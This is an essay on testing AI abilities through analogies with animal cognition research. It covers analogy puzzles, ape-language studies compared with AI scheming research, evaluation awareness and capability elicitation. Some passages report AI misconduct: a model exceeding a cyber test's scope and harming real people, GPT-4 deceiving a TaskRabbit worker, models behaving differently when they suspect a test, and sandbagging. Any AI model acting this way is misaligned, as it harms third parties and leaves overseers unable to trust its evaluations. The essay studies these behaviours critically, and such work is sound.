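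Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. But when a model had written a correct program for an original puzzle and then failed another test, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21 per cent of the time, so it had usually not just applied its stated rule. This is good evidence of inconsistency, but weaker evidence of a difference from people, because Beger, Yi and Mitchell did not give people the five tests and ran most of the models at low reasoning settings.

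*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new tasks, partly because recent models might have trained on the old ones. The best of the openly available models tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids in even a quarter of the tasks. In the models' internal representations, tasks that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, clustered together even when their rules were quite different. Tasks built on the same intended idea, such as "inside and outside", clustered much less. The models had therefore formed general categories, though mostly not the ones the designers had in mind. Counting that alone as a failure would be mechanistic chauvinism, but failing to solve all ten grids is a real weakness whatever categories a model uses.

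### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The two views clash most clearly over a type of puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students, and GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

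Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing patterns from its training data, and tried less familiar versions of the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale, with scrambled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. For example, if an alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r, and x y l k changes to x y l w, then f z t n should change to f z t j, because j follows n. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 per cent and did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabets became stranger, and GPT-4 averaged 45 per cent. On the hardest puzzles, people and models both did badly with every alphabet.

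In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled version also tests counting. To find what follows n, a model has to locate n in an unfamiliar list, and language models were bad at keeping track of positions. Webb and colleagues gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code to look up letters' positions and did about as well as people. The researchers compare the problem to testing children or animals, where an extra demand can hide an ability. This is de Waal's argument, though they do not mention him.

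Some of the gain may have come from thinking step by step rather than from the counting, because they told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also asked their models directly which letter came next, or before, in each scrambled alphabet, and the models were generally right. The f z t n puzzle requires no other counting, although other types, such as sorting a jumbled string, require more.

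A better test would print each letter's position beside it and change nothing else. Scores should return to about where they were with the normal alphabet if counting was the obstacle, and stay low if the model depended on familiar sequences. Among the wrong answers, f z t o would suggest that the model had reverted to the ordinary alphabet, and f z t r that it had counted one letter too far.

Looking inside a model may also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traces the parts of two small models that carry the rule in simple letter puzzles. One type of puzzle replaces the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, so b c d becomes a c d. After two examples, one of the models got the unchanged last letter right every time but the new first letter only 24 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that finding the neighbouring letter is the hard part,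 but a model that just copied the string would produce a similar pattern.

The counting reply does not explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Webb's group had also used three-by-three grids of digits with the bottom-right digit missing. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people did slightly better than before. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's location in all nine positions, so the drop was not due to misreading the layout. Perhaps it did well with the gap at the end because filling it in just meant continuing the text. On balance, the evidence supports Lewis and Mitchell's view that these models were fragile. It also supports the narrower point made by Webb's group, that a low score with a scrambled alphabet does not rule out an ability to reason by analogy. Both groups tested models that are now long out of date.

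Harder tests do not always make a model look less capable. Language models have often matched people on stories about what a character believes, then failed when researchers changed small details. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the stories with games in which a player has to predict an opponent's moves. One was rock-paper-scissors, with the choices renamed J, Q and Z so that the models could not rely on familiar associations with the words. GPT-5 adjusted to more sophisticated opponents and outperformed the human players.

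### Washoe, Nim and AI scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compare studies of AI "scheming" with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper does not draw on de Waal for this comparison.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase. Francine Patterson reported still more from a gorilla called Koko. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded Nim's sessions and analysed them statistically. The recordings showed that trainers were unconsciously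 prompting Nim with the signs they expected. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. He might just have been making signs until food arrived. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues blame four faults: excitement about an astonishing idea, too few safeguards against researchers' wishful thinking, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and no clear theory of what would count as language. They find similar problems in research on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving an online test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions.

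Summerfield and colleagues also propose a useful control. Some experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut itself down, and treat any reluctance to shut down as a bad sign. Researchers could also give the model conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, its behaviour in the first experiment would be poor evidence of a wish to survive. They want better evidence because they take the danger of AI scheming seriously.

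A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied on an online forum. He accepted much of the criticism but argued that the need for controls depends on the aim. Controls are essential for showing how likely a model is to misbehave. They matter less for showing that it is capable of something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be luck. They matter least in red-teaming, where testers look for failures, because one failure is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. He also defended words such as "wants" and "believes", since a model can play a character with goals, and users mostly deal with that character.

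He is right about red-teaming, as long as nobody treats one failure as a measure of how often failures happen. His point about capability needs more care, because even a single impressive case has to be checked for simpler explanations. Washoe's "water bird" also looked too clever to be luck, but she could have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both.

De Waal recommended sympathy with animals as a way to understand them. The Gardners and Patterson sympathised strongly with their apes, and according to Summerfield and colleagues, this made them poor judges of what they saw. Terrace was sympathetic too, and once hoped that Nim would interpret for wild chimpanzees, but he had recordings that could show he was wrong. Sympathy can suggest what to test for, as it did with de Waal's bored chimpanzees, but researchers still have to check those ideas against the scores.

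## Where the comparison with animals holds and where it fails

Animal research has examples that support both views, and Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that its methods can protect AI research from both errors. They do not cite de Waal, but their main example resembles his. To test whether an animal can keep track of a hidden object, researchers put a reward in a container, move the container behind a screen, leave the reward there and then show the animal that the container is empty. An animal that has kept track of the reward should look behind the screen. Dogs often failed to find it, and researchers at first concluded that they lacked the ability. Later research showed that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

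Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with image recognition. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, sometimes name the objects in photographs more accurately than people do. But if researchers alter the photographs in ways people wouldn't notice, the networks' accuracy drops sharply. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

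With both animals and AI, researchers changed one feature of a test and checked how the scores changed. This method works on anything that gives answers, so this part of the comparison holds. Other parts depend on facts about animals that may not be true of AI.

### Kinship

De Waal infers similar minds from similar behaviour on the basis of shared descent, which AI lacks. His warning about failed tests does not depend on shared descent, since a distracting container can spoil a test for a robot as easily as for a dog. Voudouris and colleagues defend what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can emerge from systems with very different structures if their parts are arranged in the right way. If so, a computer could have a mind without being related to anything that has one, though the thesis is not evidence that any particular computer does.

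Training on human text might play the role for language models that common ancestry plays for apes. What people write reflects how they think, and a system that predicts their writing well may have had to learn some of the same processes. But training also rewards humanlike text, whatever processes produce it. Young chimpanzees pant when tickled, much as children laugh, and they are unlikely to have copied this from people, so common ancestry is a good explanation. With a language model, copying is always a possible explanation, so its humanlike text is much weaker evidence of humanlike processes than the chimpanzees' panting is.

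In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out that a model may write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right. It could have picked up the phrase from people without the doubt that usually goes with it. A tester can easily check this by comparing answers with and without the phrase. If the hedged answers are wrong more often, the model is doing more than copying a polite habit.

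The image networks learned to produce the same labels as people, but through a different process. This suggests that learning from people does not guarantee learning to do things as people do. A similarity that the model could not have learned from its training data would be better evidence of a shared process. Researchers could, for instance, remove every description and example of some common human mistake from the training text and see whether the model still made it. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to be sure they had removed every instance. Looking inside the model, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend, may be more practical. For now, training on human text is a good reason to look for humanlike processes in a model, but not to assume them.

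### The subject's cooperation

A test can reveal an ability only if the subject uses it. De Waal's chimpanzees stopped trying on the touch task because they were bored, and an animal may also be too frightened to perform. A language model doesn't get bored in this way, and testers can start each run afresh. But the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

Current models do consider the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation measures whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how capable it is. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test,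 its good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour.

In its audit of the finished model, Anthropic checked whether treating a situation as a test affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether the model would have made better or worse choices if it had not treated the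 situation as a test.

There is less evidence about tests of ability. In July 2026 UK AISI tested the computer-security skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people involved were simulated.

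So models do think about being tested during tests of ability. The usual worry about such tests is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, perhaps to seem less dangerous. In this incident, the thought of being tested did not make Mythos 5 sandbag. It may not explain the model's actions either, because Mythos 5 often acted the same way in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

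A model could fake good behaviour or incompetence, but it cannot fake solving a problem that is beyond it. In a test of conduct, a bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues accordingly advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model seems to believe the situation isn't real. In a test of ability, a good result is more informative, provided the model has not cheated or seen the answers, because a bad result could mean either that the model couldn't solve the problem or that it didn't try.

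Looking at the early trials separately, as de Waal did with his chimpanzees, would not help if a model recognised the test from the first line and held back throughout. A tester could instead set the same problems twice, once as an obvious exam and once as part of ordinary work. If the scores matched, recognising the test would not be affecting the model's performance on that ability, however often the model mentioned it. But tests become harder to disguise as models get better at recognising them.

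### The purpose of the test

Some questions call for a human standard, such as whether a model can replace a translator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, gives another example. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk is whether a model can functionally replace rare experts, because the shortage of such experts is what limits the development of novel weapons.

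Comparing a system with people is less suitable for finding out what it can do at all. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2016), a paper based on a 2014 lecture, was an early attempt to separate the two questions. He argued that a specialised system needs a test of how well it does its task, while a general system needs a test of its abilities, including its ability to learn new tasks. One option he discussed was to adapt IQ tests and other tests made for people or animals. Another was to derive the problems and their difficulty from the mathematics of computation, so that difficulty would not depend on how hard people found them.

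*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) is a recent attempt at something similar. One puzzle begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. To continue it, the solver must spell the English names of the months backwards, keep the first three letters and add the number of the month. The test measures each possible description of a sequence in bits, and a description needs more bits if a language model finds its text less probable. The puzzle is fair only if no rival rule can explain the terms in almost as few bits. Here the shortest description takes 128.3 bits, and a rival would have to take 148.9 or fewer to make the puzzle unfair. Repeating the terms word for word takes 162.9 bits, too many to count as a rival.

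This replaces human opinion about which answer is natural with a calculation. The calculation still depends partly on people, because the language model learned from human text. The names of the months have short descriptions only because people write about them so often. The puzzle would be unfair to a system that had never encountered a human calendar, much as a test with a flat string is unfair to a gibbon.

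Safety testers have a harder job, since they may want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, and one failure is not enough to show that. After release, many other people will try the model with different prompts, better tools and more computing time, any of which might remove the obstacle that made it fail. Before concluding that the ability is missing, testers therefore change the prompts, tools or computing time to bring out the best the model can do, which is called elicitation. Beck did much the same for his gibbons by raising the strings.

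A model's safety training may hide what it can do, because a refusal can look like an inability. Anthropic tested whether a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with less safety training could plan and run a simulated campaign of covert political influence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the variant was more capable in this test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Its performance is closer to what Opus 5.5 could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

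Obstacles can also come from the equipment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. But the model also showed poor judgement, which better tools would not fix. For example, it overestimated the originality of a small variation on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold, but he expects someone will eventually find a way round such weaknesses and doubts that tests like this one will give advance warning.

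Even under good conditions, a test cannot show the limit of a model's abilities if its tasks are too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for such a limit. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

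No tester can try every prompt and tool, but testers can report how the score changed as they put in more effort. If the score levelled off well before they stopped, the claim that the ability is missing is fairly strong, but if it was still rising, it is only a minimum estimate of the ability.

### Uneven abilities

An examiner who has seen a person do research mathematics can assume that the person can also count coffee mugs, but can't safely assume the same of an AI system.

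*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original question. An original had to be simple and need no expertise, and a wrong answer had to seem absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models also had to get the original wrong at least once in four tries.

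The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the related questions in a family, they averaged 86 per cent. As with the five tests in *PotARCin*, some of that drop comes simply from requiring several correct answers. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, gets four in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already got wrong, the scores overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but they still show that leading models sometimes get such questions wrong.

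Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. One explanation is that a model cannot use reasoning to recover a detail it missed in the picture. In *StateSight* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, the models' most common error was also to misread the image. On everyday reasoning in text, the human advantage has shrunk or disappeared. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions, but its developers have now crossed out the claim that this beats every model they have tested.

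De Waal might have used Umwelt to explain the picture errors, since the models seem to perceive a picture differently from the people who wrote the questions. The errors would still count against the models, because these questions test whether a model can see what is in the picture.

In October 2026, a month before Kelly and colleagues published their exam, an AI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and most researchers believed that even the best method would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method in which the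 exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal research model found the core algorithm without human input, in 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a formal version of the proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Those who think human-style tests underrate AI can say that an examiner who used the mugs as an entrance exam might have rejected a system capable of the proof. Those who think such tests overrate AI can say that anyone who saw the proof and then trusted the system with the mugs might find that it fails. These readings are compatible, and both reject the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people must be equally so for a machine.

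But the two results come from different models, and nobody has published the research model's score on the easy questions. METR's tests offer some evidence from a single system. Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no earlier public model had managed, yet it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In September, METR found that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on "verifiable tasks", but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

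The 3-SAT result rules out the claim that models can only repeat answers from their training data, since no such algorithm was known. It also rules out a Clever Hans explanation, because no person guided the model to the algorithm and a proof's correctness does not depend on who is watching. It does not show that the model reasons as a mathematician does, or how often it fails on problems of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* rules out the claim that a high score on a single try makes a model dependable. But it also counts against the idea that the best models lack the abilities it tests, because the same five models scored 100 per cent when Kelly and colleagues gave them four tries and counted their best.

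One result records a best performance and the other tests for consistency. Which matters more depends on whether someone can check the answers. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can reject the failed attempts, so the model would be far more useful than its success rate suggests. Now suppose a model is right 97 per cent of the time at each step of a 100-step job, and nobody checks its work. It has only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing without an error, which would make it far less useful than its accuracy at each step suggests.

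Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin would replace single scores with a profile of each system's strengths and weaknesses, which suits such uneven abilities. To explain the weaknesses, researchers would still need experiments like Beck's. They could give the models an accurate written description of each mug instead of the picture and ask the same question. If the models then counted correctly every time, the problem was reading the picture, but if they kept making the same mistakes, it was something else.
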